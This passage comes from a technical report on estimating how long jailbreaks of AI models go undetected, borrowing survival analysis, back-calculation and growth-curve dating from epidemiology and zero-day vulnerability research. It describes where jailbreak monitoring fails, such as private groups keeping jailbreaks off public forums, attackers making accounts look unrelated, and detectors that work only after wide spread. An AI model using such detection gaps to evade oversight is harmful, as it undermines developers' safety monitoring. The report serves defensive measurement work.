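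| D | In use from the first day of a 30-day log, model released 88 days before detection | 30 to 88 days |

To find which intervals can hold probability, the method sorts all the bounds and selects each interval that runs from a lower bound to an upper bound directly after it. Here those intervals are 10 to 20 days and 30 to 40 days. *Gone with the Record* (2022) proves that the rest can be ignored, because moving probability from anywhere else into one of these intervals never makes the data less likely.

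The method then starts with a guess at how to divide the probability and improves it in rounds. The first guess puts half in each interval. Jailbreak A must belong to the first interval and C and D to the second, but B could belong to either, so it counts as half a jailbreak in each. The totals are 1.5 and 2.5 out of 4, so the next guess is 0.375 and 0.625. Splitting B in those proportions gives 0.344 and 0.656, and further rounds converge to one third and two thirds.

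An estimated two thirds of lags therefore exceed 20 days. The estimate doesn't show how lags are spread within each interval. *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) explains that the likelihood is the same whatever shape the curve takes there. So the developer can read off *S*(20) or *S*(30), but not *S*(35).

The estimate also puts no probability beyond 40 days, which is too optimistic because jailbreak C has no useful upper bound and D's true lag was 69 days. The likelihood is highest for 30 to 40 days only because B, C and D could all fall there. More data would correct this slowly. According to *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021), the error can shrink with only the cube root of the sample size. Halving it would then take about eight times as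 many jailbreaks, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

Charniga and colleagues advise against replacing each range with its midpoint to use a simpler method, because this can bias the results. Jailbreak D, for instance, would then have a lag of 59 days. Charniga and colleagues also point out that both ends of a delay may be uncertain. For example, the first use and the detection of Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 both fell somewhere between 9 and 12 June.

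### Jailbreaks missing from the data

Censored jailbreaks appear in the developer's records with a bound instead of an exact value, while undetected ones are missing entirely, which is called truncation. A jailbreak first used ten days ago can be in the records only if its lag was ten days or less, so recent jailbreaks always seem to have been found quickly.

Leaving out cases that have not yet ended can make the average lag look much too short. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, studied 304 people who had died with COVID-19 in the UK by 5 April 2020. These people died on average 7.1 days after their first symptoms. But most had fallen ill in the second half of March, and people who fell ill then but died after 5 April were not in the sample. After correction, the estimated average under one family of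 models was between 19 and 36 days, depending on the method.

To make the correction, the researcher divides each likelihood term by the probability that the case could have entered the data. For a jailbreak with an exact lag *t*, first used *a* days before the data were collected, the term becomes

$$\frac{f(t)}{F(a)}, \qquad F(a) = 1 - S(a)$$

Suppose three jailbreaks were in use on a new model from its release day, and the developer detected them after 3, 10 and 20 days. The developer calculates the typical lag on day 30, without knowing how many others are still undetected. The plain average is 11 days. An exponential model with the correction gives a mean of 18 days and implies that the developer has found about 81% of the jailbreaks in use since release.

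This conclusion is weak because the three lags are only 1.4 times as likely under a mean of 18 days as under a mean so long that detection was equally likely on each of the 30 days. With a mean that long, the developer would have found almost none of the jailbreaks in that time. We therefore can't tell from three early detections whether the developer finds most jailbreaks within a month or hardly any.

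With more data, the developer can make the correction without assuming a shape. Suppose it has the following counts at the end of March.

| Month of first use | Detected in the same month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| February | 4 | 3 | Not yet possible |
| March | 4 | Not yet possible | Not yet possible |

In the raw totals, 12 of the 21 jailbreaks (57%) were detected in the month of first use and only 3 (14%) took two months. Seaman and colleagues describe a version of Kaplan–Meier that works backwards from the longest lag. Only the 10 jailbreaks first used in January could have a recorded lag of two months, and 3 of them (30%) did. Of the 14 January and February jailbreaks with shorter lags, 6 took one month. The estimated share detected in the month of first use is therefore (1 − 3/10) × (1 − 6/14) = 40%, and the remaining 30% took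 one month. The average lag rises from 0.57 months to 0.9.

This assumes that detection was equally fast in all three months. More seriously, the percentages cover only jailbreaks that the developer detects within two months. If another ten jailbreaks from January were still undetected, the table would look the same. As Seaman and colleagues stress, no method can recover the number of undetected jailbreaks from these data alone. A fitted curve can give an estimate only by extending its assumed shape past the last observation. In their COVID-19 data, the estimated share of delays over 30 days ranged from 21% to 88% across models, while the share in the sample was 2%.

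When the date of first use is only bounded, *a* is also uncertain, so the developer has to account for censoring and truncation in the same model. Epidemiologists do this routinely. For example, *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* does it for the delays from symptoms to hospital admission and death.

Grouping jailbreaks by month of detection instead of month of first use introduces another error. If new jailbreaks are becoming more common, each month's detections will include too many that started recently and so have short lags. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping by the first event and correcting for truncation. They warn against also correcting for growth, because making both corrections can overestimate the lag early in an outbreak.

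Some sources miss the short lags instead. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) explains truncation with the example of a study of people in a retirement home, which leaves out everyone who died before moving in. Published criminal cases probably omit short-lived jailbreaks in the same way. A developer that mixes such cases with its own detections would need to correct each source separately.

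### Why keeping flagged conversations longer can mislead

Kaplan–Meier uses the jailbreaks still under observation to represent the censored ones. This is reasonable if censoring is unrelated to how long the lag would have been. A fixed 30-day log meets this condition because it cuts off every lag longer than 30 days at the same point.

Keeping flagged conversations longer than others biases the estimate. Suppose ten jailbreaks all have lags of more than 30 days. Detectors flagged the first uses of five of them, so those records survive and show lags of 60 days. Detectors missed the first uses of the other five, which had lags of 180 days. Their early records are gone, so the developer knows only that their lags exceed 30 days. After day 30, the estimator uses only the five flagged jailbreaks. Their lags all end at day 60, so the estimated curve drops to zero there, even though half of the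 ten jailbreaks lasted another four months.

The extra records have made the estimate worse. Turnbull's estimator wouldn't help, because it makes a similar assumption about how the bounds arise. The simplest remedy is to cut every lag off at 30 days when estimating the curve, even where older flagged text survives. The curve will then be right up to 30 days. The developer can still use the flagged text to date individual jailbreaks, and it can bound the share that lasted beyond 60 days by assuming first that all the quiet jailbreaks lasted that long and then that none did.

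### Jailbreaks that end before anyone detects them

A routine patch or the model's retirement may also end a jailbreak before the developer detects it. Statisticians call detection and these other endings competing risks, because whichever comes first prevents the others.

Suppose detection has a constant hazard of 1/60 per day, and patches and retirement together have a hazard of 1/30. On average some ending comes after 20 days, and it is detection only a third of the time. The developer could then report three quite different figures:

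- **The average lag of the jailbreaks it detects is 20 days.** This is short because slow cases usually end in some other way first.
- **The average would be 60 days if nothing else ended jailbreaks.** Kaplan–Meier estimates this hypothetical lag if the developer enters the other endings as right-censored and they are independent of detection.
- **The share it detects within 60 days is 32%.** A reader who took one minus the Kaplan–Meier curve as this share would get 63%.

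The correct share comes from adding up the chance of detection on each day, counting only jailbreaks that have not yet ended in any way:

$$P(\text{detected by } t) = \int_0^t h_D(s)\, S_{\text{all}}(s)\, ds$$

where *h*_D is the hazard of detection and *S*_all the probability that no ending has yet occurred. For a safety case, this share is more informative than the average lag, because a developer that replaces its models often could have a short average lag while missing most jailbreaks.

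Hospitals usually know when a patient dies of something else, but a developer doesn't know when a patch ends a jailbreak it has never detected. It can apply the formula only if it learns of such cases later, perhaps from an old forum post. It should then record both when the jailbreak stopped working and when it was recognised, because the discovery lag runs until recognition even though the jailbreak could no longer be exploited after the patch.

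### Survival studies of software vulnerabilities

Software researchers have used these methods on known vulnerabilities, most of which are listed in a public catalogue as CVEs. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, timed fixes to the core of the Linux operating system. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, did the same for about 9,800 software projects. The website ZeroDayClock tracks how soon attackers exploit newly published flaws, and its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* explains the method.

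| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus, Weiner and colleagues | Code change that introduced the flaw | First fix in each supported version | 1,976 days |
| Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues | First public mention | Last code change that mentions the flaw | 34 days |
| ZeroDayClock | Publication | First evidence of exploitation | 771 days for 2018, 0 for 2025 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | First evidence of exploitation | First evidence of a patch | 7.6 days, for 59 flaws |

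A discovery lag runs from the first exploitation to the day the vendor recognised the flaw, and none of these durations measures that. The last row comes closest, but it corresponds to total exposure, including the time to fix. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for the dates on which vendors received and acknowledged reports, and found none for any of 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities.

The Linux study has the same problem as a developer whose logs start too late. Linux moved to its current system for recording changes on 16 April 2005, without its earlier history, and many flaws trace back to that day's first entry. Their true lifetimes are longer than the records show, so they should count as right-censored. The longest lifetime in every version is 7,396 days, just over 20 years, which is consistent with a start on that date. The researchers acknowledge that the missing history makes absolute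 lifetimes uncertain, and they rely on comparisons between versions. They also leave out flaws with no recorded fix, although Kaplan–Meier could have included them.

The same flaw often appears in several Linux versions, so the study's 6,464 flaws produced 32,857 lifetimes. To measure uncertainty in their comparisons, the researchers resampled whole flaws instead of single lifetimes. A developer that finds one jailbreak family on five models should likewise not treat it as five independent cases.

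*The Secret Life of CVEs* shows how much a cut-off can change the median. It limited the analysis to fixes within a year of publication, which reduced about 97,700 cases to 62,800, with a median of 34 days. If all the excluded cases took longer than a year, the median for the full set would be a little under 150 days.

Truncation accounts for part of the dramatic fall in exploitation delays that ZeroDayClock's figures suggest. The site includes only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so a flaw published in 2025 could appear in the figures of May 2026 only if attackers exploited it within about 16 months. The 2018 median of 771 days is longer than any delay that could have been recorded for the 2025 flaws by then.

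Truncation can't explain all of it, because flaws exploited by the day of publication would enter the data whatever their year, and their number rose from about 52 for 2018 to about 261 for 2025. Better record-keeping might explain some of that rise. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that almost nobody kept catalogues of exploited flaws in 2018, and that the site confuses the date of exploitation with the date an exploit became available. Jericho works on a rival commercial database, which lists 89 flaws exploited before disclosure in 2024, compared with the site's 320.

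*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) redraws the site's data as survival curves and checks them against an EU database. The median in that database fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 5 days for those published in 2023. But 1,628 of its 1,632 records also appear in the US government's catalogue, so Mayoral-Vilches claims only that the trend holds under a different dating method, not that a separate source confirms it. The curves also cover only flaws that attackers eventually exploited, so each must fall to zero. A curve based only on detected jailbreaks would also fall to zero, however many jailbreaks went undetected.

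Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's record-keeping is the best model for a developer. They treat each date as the latest time the event could have happened, and record its source and precision. When exploitation and a patch have the same date, they leave the order undetermined instead of recording a gap of zero. Because they could trace every date, they discovered that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first run were the dates when someone published exploit code. After they corrected this, the median time between exploitation and patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6, and later corrections and new data brought it to 7.6.

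They also do not enter a lag as right-censored just because the patch date is missing, which would treat the vulnerability as still unpatched in November 2026. Of the 3,758 vulnerabilities, 3,168 have no dated evidence of a patch, but many of these probably had a patch whose date nobody recorded, and 821 of them link to a page tagged as a patch. A lag is right-censored only when there is evidence that it exceeds the bound. A developer that finds no record of when a jailbreak's use began has no such evidence, and should enter only the bounds it can support.

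## Working backwards from growth in use

Survival methods need detection lags from many past jailbreaks. A developer investigating just one can instead try to trace the growth in its number of users back to the start. Epidemiologists similarly use later diagnoses to estimate when a disease began to spread. Their methods assume fairly regular spread or mutation, but jailbreaks often don't spread or change that regularly.

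### Back-calculation

In the 1980s, health officials could count people diagnosed with AIDS but not people newly infected with HIV, who might have no symptoms for a decade. Brookmeyer and colleagues proposed a way to estimate past infections from the diagnoses, as Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, explain. If *I*(*s*) people become infected in period *s*, and *f*(*d*) is the probability that diagnosis comes *d* periods after infection, the expected number of diagnoses in period *t* is

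$$D(t) = \sum_{s \le t} I(s)\, f(t-s)$$

A researcher who knows *D* and *f* can work backwards to *I*, so the method is called back-calculation. Each term has a counterpart for jailbreaks.

| Term | HIV | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| *I*(*s*) | People infected in period *s* | Accounts that first succeed with the jailbreak in week *s* |
| *f*(*d*) | Chance of diagnosis *d* periods after infection | Chance that the developer detects an account *d* weeks after its first success |
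| *D*(*t*) | People diagnosed in period *t* | Accounts detected in week *t* |

A developer may ban accounts for harmful requests before it realises that they all use the same jailbreak, so these counts can start before the detection date.

Suppose the developer detects 10, 30, 40 and 20 accounts in weeks 9 to 12, and knows that it detects half of all accounts in the week they start using the jailbreak and the other half a week later. The 10 accounts detected in week 9 are half of those that started that week, so 20 started. The developer detects the other 10 in week 10, so the remaining 20 of that week's 30 detections are accounts that started in week 10. Those are half of that week's new accounts, so 40 started. The same steps give 40 for week 11 and none for week 12, which puts first use in week 9.

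The calculation is very sensitive to errors. If the developer had detected 12 accounts instead of 10 in week 9, the answers would be 24, 36, 44 and −4. Sun and colleagues describe this instability, which researchers usually control by requiring the infection curve to be smooth. Smoothing suits a gradual epidemic, but if use of a jailbreak jumped after a single forum post, it would spread some of the new users over the weeks before the post and make first use look too early.

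The delay distribution can also change over time. New HIV treatments in the 1990s lengthened the time from infection to AIDS, so researchers had to adapt the method. With a jailbreak, the distribution changes on the day the developer recognises the jailbreak, because staff then start looking for every account that uses it. The developer should end the series of counts on that day or use a different delay distribution from then on.

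### Two histories with the same counts

The main obstacle is that the developer usually doesn't know *f* and can't work out both *f* and *I* from the detection counts. The table shows two invented histories that produce the same counts.

| | Recent start | Early start |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that start | 20 in week 9, 40 in week 10, 40 in week 11 | 50 in week 1, 50 in week 2 |
| Delay before detection | Half in the same week, half a week later | 20% after eight weeks, 40% after nine, 40% after ten |
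| Detected in week 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Detected in week 10 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Detected in week 11 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Detected in week 12 | 20 | 20 |

The jailbreak was first used eight weeks earlier in the second history, but a developer who had only the bottom four rows could not tell which history had happened.

HIV researchers faced the same difficulty with real data. In *Uncertainty About the Incubation Period of AIDS and its Impact on Backcalculation* (1992), Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell estimated the delay from infection to AIDS in three groups of patients and got substantially different answers. The estimates all fitted the national AIDS counts about equally well but implied very different infection curves. They concluded that back-calculation may be too unreliable to use without other sources of information. They had already warned in *The Impact of Uncertainty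 in the AIDS Incubation Period* (1991) that the delay probably differs between populations. It probably differs between jailbreak users too, so a delay measured on careless hobbyists would be a poor estimate for attackers who try to hide.

Recent infections are especially hard to estimate. In a comment on Bacchetti and colleagues' work, Carlin and Gelman pointed out that infections could jump in the last year or two with little effect on the number of diagnoses. In the early-start history above, nobody who began using the jailbreak after week 4 could have been among the accounts detected by week 12. This difficulty matters less for dating first use than for estimating how many people are using the jailbreak now.

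One partial solution is to use evidence of how old each case is. *Estimates of the HIV undiagnosed population in Belgium* sorts new diagnoses by clinical stage. It assumes a median delay of ten years for people who already have AIDS and three months for people with signs of recent infection, and estimates the remaining delays together with the number of infections. A developer with 30 days of logs could similarly separate accounts that started using the jailbreak during those 30 days from accounts that were already using it when the logs began. That would distinguish the two histories in the table, but it would not date the earlier one precisely. The developer could also measure the delay directly by planting test jailbreaks.

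### Extending a growth curve back to one user

A simpler method ignores detection delays and follows the growth curve back until it reaches one user. Suppose a jailbreak has 4 users on 7 June, 8 on 10 June and 16 on 13 June. The number doubles every three days, so there were 2 users on 4 June and 1 on 1 June, six days before the first count. In general, if there are *N* users at time *t* and the number doubles every *T* days, the estimated start is

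$$t_0 = t - T\log_2 N$$

Undercounting makes this date too late. If the developer sees only one user in eight, there were really 32 users on 7 June, and the estimate moves back nine days to 23 May. The share of users detected so far can also be much smaller than the share eventually detected, because in a fast-growing group most members are new. Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024), in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, simulated the early spread of COVID-19 in Wuhan with a 15% chance of detecting each infection. When their simulations reached the number of cases in the real data, only about 5% of infections had been detected.

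An error in the doubling time matters more the further back the curve extends. *Quantitative clarification of key questions about COVID-19 epidemiology* (2020) gives the example of 1,024 cases on 20 January, which takes ten doublings from a single case. The first case was on 31 December if cases doubled every two days, but on 1 December if they doubled every five.

Estimates of when COVID-19 began spreading in Italy show how much can go wrong. In *Tracking the onset date of the community spread of SARS-CoV-2*, Delatorre, Mir and colleagues (2020) worked backwards from early deaths. In *Could the new coronavirus have infected humans prior November 2019?*, Tichopád, Pecen and Sedlák (2021) worked backwards from early reported cases. *A Framework for a Statistical Characterization of Epidemic Cycles* fitted a curve to the whole first wave, while *New statistical RI index allow to better track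 the dynamics of COVID-19* used only the first ten days of case counts.

| Source | Data | Estimated start in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Tichopád and colleagues | New cases, 28 February to 15 March | 22 January 2020 |
| Delatorre and colleagues | Early deaths | 13 January 2020 |
| *A Framework for a Statistical Characterization of Epidemic Cycles* | Total cases, February to July | About 1 December 2019 |
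| *New statistical RI index allow to better track the dynamics of COVID-19* | Daily cases from 24 February | Mid-October 2019 |

The October date is the least credible. It assumes growth of 2.4% a day, or a doubling time of about 30 days, whereas Delatorre and colleagues found doubling times of two to three days. The paper that gives the October date describes its first ten days of data as untrustworthy. It traces the curve back only to ten new infections a day, and following the same curve back to one would put the start in July 2019.

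Even a curve that fits well can give a doubtful date. For China, Tichopád and colleagues first estimated 8 December 2019. When they dropped the irregular early counts, the fit improved and the estimate moved 11 days earlier, but the 95% interval ran from 31 October to 22 December. Delatorre and colleagues' interval for Italy is only four days wide, but they caution that it omits uncertainty about the death rate and the delay before death. *Inferring epidemic parameters for COVID-19 from fatality counts in Mumbai* (2020) gives a range of about six weeks for that city's first case.

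Chance also matters when there are few users. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2020), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, explain that outbreaks that survive tend to be the ones that had a lucky, fast start. Extending their later, slower growth back to one case therefore gives a date that is too early on average. In the simplest version of their formula, if an outbreak has a probability *p* of surviving, the error is

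$$T\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

For a jailbreak with a 30% chance of catching on and a doubling time of three days, the estimated start date would be about five days too early on average, though individual cases vary. *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models* (2023) shows that a slow start delays all later growth without much changing the shape of the later curve.

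### Why jailbreaks rarely grow so steadily

One person might use a jailbreak alone for 60 days before posting it on a forum. If the number of users then follows the curve above, the method puts first use six days before the first count and misses nearly all of the private period. Small private groups, such as the one that kept the Anarchy family off Reddit for 142 days, cause the same error.

A popular post can also make the estimate too early. If 100 people start using a jailbreak on the day it is posted and the number then doubles every three days, tracing the growth back to one user gives a start about 20 days before the post, when there may have been no users. Delatorre and colleagues had this problem with countries where many travellers brought in the virus separately. For France, they estimated a start on 15 January assuming one initial case, 24 January assuming ten and 3 February assuming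 a hundred. If many people try an old jailbreak on a new model's release day, the estimated start could likewise fall before the model existed.

Automated accounts can produce a smooth growth curve even when a jailbreak isn't spreading. Someone who runs 4, then 8, then 16 accounts may just be buying more of them after months of testing with one. The developer should therefore try to count operators instead of accounts, although attackers have good reason to make their accounts look unrelated.

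It is also unclear whether ordinary use grows exponentially. In Piet and colleagues' reconstruction of 2023, one jailbreak after another rises until it dominates the daily sample. But those curves come from votes on a website, smoothed over 14 days, so they show changes in popularity rather than the number of successful uses.

### Estimating the start from the first few sightings

A developer with only a handful of early sightings can't fit a growth curve, but it may still be able to estimate a start date. In *Dating first cases of COVID-19*, Roberts, Rossman and Jarić (2021) reversed a method that conservationists use to estimate when a species died out, based on its last few sightings. They used the five to ten earliest dates on which each country reported cases. The estimate is a weighted sum of those dates, with weights from extreme value theory, which describes how the earliest records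 in a long series tend to be spaced. The method therefore needs no growth rate or detection rate.

In another invented case, a developer finds successful uses of a jailbreak on 30 May and on 1, 2, 4 and 5 June. The formula gives a start date of around 27 May, about three days before the first sighting. For the countries Roberts and colleagues studied, the median estimate was likewise only 4.2 days before the first verified case. For China they estimated 17 November 2019, with a 95% interval reaching back to 4 October.

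The result depends heavily on a few dates. When Jijón and colleagues repeated the analysis for China with corrected case data, both the estimate and its interval changed a lot. Roberts and colleagues' interval for France began on 4 January 2020, but doctors had already used old medical records to identify a patient who was in hospital with COVID-19 on 27 December 2019.

A more basic problem is that Roberts and colleagues deliberately remove isolated early cases. They first test whether the earliest case fits the spacing of the later ones. If it comes *g* days before the next sighting, and the *k* − 1 gaps between the *k* later sightings are *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, starting with the earliest, the test calculates

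$$S = \frac{g}{g + 2g_1 + 3g_2 + 4g_3 + \dots}, \qquad p = (1-S)^{k-1}$$

Suppose the developer also finds a successful use on 3 May, 27 days before the next one. The later gaps are 2, 1, 2 and 1 days, so *S* = 27/47 and *p* is about 0.03. The test would reject the 3 May use as an outlier. This suits epidemiologists dating the start of the main outbreak, because an infected traveller may have passed the virus to nobody. But if the 3 May success is genuine, it is the earliest known use of the jailbreak, and removing it would make the estimated lag more than three weeks too short.

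Removing Italy's earliest case had a similar effect, moving Roberts and colleagues' estimated start from 1 January 2020 to 20 February. The interval around the earlier estimate went back to August 2019. The developer should check such an outlier by reading the prompt and the model's answer instead of relying on a test of spacing.

Jijón and colleagues use more of the data by simulating outbreaks that begin with one infection, keeping 5,000 whose daily case counts resemble the real ones, and measuring how long each took to reach the last counted case. This dates the first infection in Wuhan to 28 November 2019, with a 95% range from 2 November to 9 December. On simulated outbreaks with a known start, the method's median estimate was within two or three days of the truth, but those outbreaks followed the model's own assumptions. To use this method, a developer would have to know how many new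 users each existing user brings in and how likely each one is to be detected. The method also doesn't cover earlier chains of infection that died out, so it would miss an early user who told nobody about the jailbreak.

### Dating the common ancestor of variants

Geneticists can date an outbreak from differences between virus samples. As a virus spreads, it picks up mutations at a roughly steady rate, known as a molecular clock. If two samples taken on the same day differ by *d* mutations, and each line of descent gains μ mutations a day, their most recent common ancestor lived about

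$$\frac{d}{2\mu}$$

days earlier. The 2 is there because both lines have been changing. For two versions of a jailbreak that differ by 12 edits, with one edit every five days in each line, the common ancestor would be 30 days old.

The common ancestor of the sampled cases may be much younger than the outbreak. In *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021) analysed 583 virus genomes from China and dated their common ancestor to about 9 December 2019. But published reports described a case on 1 December, and newspapers reported one on 17 November. If those dates are right, the earliest lines of the virus had died out before anyone could sample them. Pekar and colleagues used simulated outbreaks to estimate the missing period, and put the first infection around 4 November if the newspaper reports were correct, or around 17 November if the first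 case was on 1 December. In their simulations, 70.3% of outbreaks died out, typically after a single infection.

A jailbreak can lose its early versions in the same way. Suppose someone writes one in February and three people adapt it, but by June every surviving copy descends from a version that one of the three wrote on 10 April. The common ancestor dates from 10 April, however many people used the other versions. A fix makes this more likely, because it may block every version except one. Any later variants would then share an ancestor from about the time of the fix, and the family tree would not show the months of earlier use.

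Missing samples have a similar effect. *An Evolutionary Portrait of the Progenitor SARS-CoV-2 and Its Dominant Offshoots* dates the virus's common ancestor a month earlier than Pekar and colleagues did, and attributes the difference to a lineage they missed by sampling only in China. A developer that collects variants only from Reddit could miss an older branch on Discord. Sampling one group too heavily can also distort the date. In *Population Genetics of SARS-CoV-2*, adding 200 samples from one cluster of infections to simulated data made two dating methods less accurate. One operator's automated accounts, all sending nearly the same prompt, would form such a cluster.

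Deliberate rewriting is an even bigger problem, because jailbreaks don't change at a steady rate. People can paste a prompt unchanged for six months, then ask an AI model to reword all of it in a few seconds. At the rate of one edit every five days, a rewrite with 100 changes would look like 500 days of evolution. People also combine parts of different jailbreaks, so a prompt may descend from several others. Comparing variants can still help show who copied from whom, but the dates should come from logs or archives.

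### Dating wide spread instead of first use

These methods work better for estimating when a jailbreak became widespread than when it was first used. Suppose a developer counts 1,024 users today and knows only that the doubling time is between two and five days. Counting back ten doublings puts the first user 20 to 50 days ago, while counting back two puts the 256th user 4 to 10 days ago. Chance also matters less once there are that many users, and the developer may have some daily counts from that period to check the growth curve against.

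The date a jailbreak became widespread is useful for a safety case because Clymer and colleagues' simulation assumes that every novice gets the jailbreak at once. A developer could use the day the jailbreak reached, say, 100 users as a rough start date for that exposure, and report first use separately. It would have to choose the threshold before looking at the data, since a higher threshold gives a later date.

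A developer that has measured its detection delays can also use back-calculation, which doesn't require knowing who the first user was. If it normally detects 40% of accounts within two weeks and has found 80 that started using the jailbreak two weeks ago, then probably about 200 accounts started then, and about 120 of them remain undetected.

Growth estimates can guide a search for first use even if they are too uncertain to date it. If the curve puts first use at 1 June and the earliest logged success is on 7 June, the developer should preserve any remaining logs from late May before they expire. If a success on 3 May were confirmed, that date would replace the estimate, however well the curve fitted the later counts.

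## What undetected software vulnerabilities suggest about undetected jailbreaks

A developer with few dated jailbreaks of its own can take a starting estimate from software security, where researchers have measured how long flaws stayed secret and how long attackers exploited them before disclosure. A study of Symantec's records puts the average attack at about ten months. A RAND study puts the average life of a secret exploit at nearly seven years, largely because it measures how long exploits stayed secret rather than how long attacks lasted.

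### Attacks in Symantec's records

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from the antivirus company Symantec. Customers who agreed to share data had let the company log every program they downloaded, which produced 32 billion reports from 11 million Windows computers. The logs included files that nobody recognised as malicious at the time, so the researchers could look back once a flaw became public:

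1. They listed publicly disclosed flaws in Windows software, with the date of each disclosure.
2. They found the antivirus signatures that Symantec had written for attacks on those flaws.
3. They collected the hashes of all the files that had set off those signatures.
4. They searched the download logs for the earliest appearance of any of those files.

If a file appeared before the flaw's disclosure, they counted the flaw as a zero-day and dated the attack from the file's first download. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of them not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of eight months and a reported mean of 312 days, though the dates in their table give a mean of about 360 days. Sixteen of the 18 attacks lasted more than two months, which is roughly how long Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer had to notice a jailbreak.

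Bilge and Dumitras call these durations lower bounds because the download logs begin only in February 2008. The earliest files exploiting two of the flaws, those used by the Conficker and Stuxnet worms, date from 5 and 13 February 2008, so those attacks may well have begun before the logs did. The average duration is about 210 days for the ten flaws disclosed in 2008 and 2009, and about 540 days for the eight disclosed in 2010 and 2011. Attackers may have become better at hiding, but the logs also cover more time before the later disclosures, which would produce the same rise.

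A lower bound on the length of an attack may still overstate the discovery lag. The researchers measured each attack up to public disclosure because they could rarely tell when the vendor first knew of the flaw. They cite earlier work showing that 80% of the flaws disclosed in 2007 had been discovered more than 30 days before disclosure, so the vendor may already have been working on a fix during some of the 312 days. The start dates can also be too early. Four of the 18 cases rest on files found on a single computer, where one false match would be enough to record a zero-day attack that never happened.

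The method also missed about eight zero-days a year that Symantec's analysts already knew about. The original paper gives the analysts' total for 2008 to 2011 as 31, but the yearly counts add up to 43, the figure that Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, use. They found four reasons for the misses:

- Some attacks came through websites, which the antivirus records did not cover.
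- Some malware changed its files from one victim to the next, so the hashes did not match. This accounted for most of the missed exploits.
- Some exploits were inside documents such as PDFs, while the download logs covered only programs.
- Some attackers chose so few targets that none of the 11 million computers was likely to be among them.

The last group probably includes some of the longest attacks, since defenders have few chances to notice an exploit used on a handful of victims. Even among the attacks the method found, 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 computers before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. If jailbreaks follow a similar pattern, a monitoring system that needs many examples may work well only after someone has posted the jailbreak.

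### RAND's collection of private exploits

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to 207 exploits that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016. RAND calls the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. Ablon and Bogart define a zero-day as a flaw for which nobody has publicly released a fix.

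Ablon and Bogart measured an exploit's life from the day BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting to the day an outsider made the flaw public. Only 127 exploits had the dates and status needed for a survival analysis. A quarter of them lasted less than 1.51 years, half lasted at least 5.07 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart had to extend the survival curve with an exponential model to estimate the mean, which was 6.9 years, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 8.8.

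They also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection each year. That is well below the roughly 13% a year implied by an exponential model with a mean of 6.9 years. The difference may partly arise because 5.7% is the median of yearly results that varied widely. The 5.7% estimate also includes exploits that the survival analysis left out.

These figures don't measure how long a flaw was exploited, because they start when a researcher privately finds it. BUSBY then needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, which a customer might use immediately, years later or never. One team that Ablon and Bogart interviewed estimated that only about half of its exploits reached customers. A flaw that BUSBY kept private for five years adds five years to the RAND data, even if nobody used it in an attack. The closest equivalent for a jailbreak is the time from the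 first working version to public posting, which can start and end at different times from the discovery lag.

The survival analysis also leaves out 21 exploits that stopped working because the vendor rewrote the code, apparently without noticing the flaw. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits end this way. The 6.9 years is therefore closer to how long a flaw would stay secret if rewrites never removed it. The same problem arises when a model update breaks an undetected jailbreak.

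### Criticisms of the RAND figures

The sample is the easiest part of the study to criticize. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, calls it small and potentially idiosyncratic, and BASIC's *Zero Days, Millions in damage* criticizes a "poor data set and flawed assumptions". Ablon and Bogart accept that their results apply only to similar collections. BUSBY also removed about 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations, so some of its most valuable work may be missing.

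Logan Brown, the chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, estimated from experience that their average life is closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. The estimate appears in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Brown didn't publish any data, but the RAND report contains some evidence for a shorter life. BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and the seven that later became public had lasted about 1.4 years on average. Ablon and Bogart left those seven out of the survival analysis because they didn't know when the sellers had found the flaws.

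Another criticism is that RAND could count only rediscovered flaws that became public, while governments want to know how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Ablon and Bogart themselves call it a "weak assumption" that public researchers resemble secret ones. Clary points out that RAND's estimate could be too high if rival agencies search different software, and that it leaves out stolen exploits. Errata Security's *Some notes on the RAND 0day report* (2017) supports the estimate, describing a 5% chance of rediscovery as about right. Bug bounty records give rates of a similar order, but over different periods.

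Data on zero-day lifespans have been slow to improve. When RAND researchers later looked for public sources for a model of cyber weapons, they found them limited in both number and quality.

### Zero-days in 2025 and 2026

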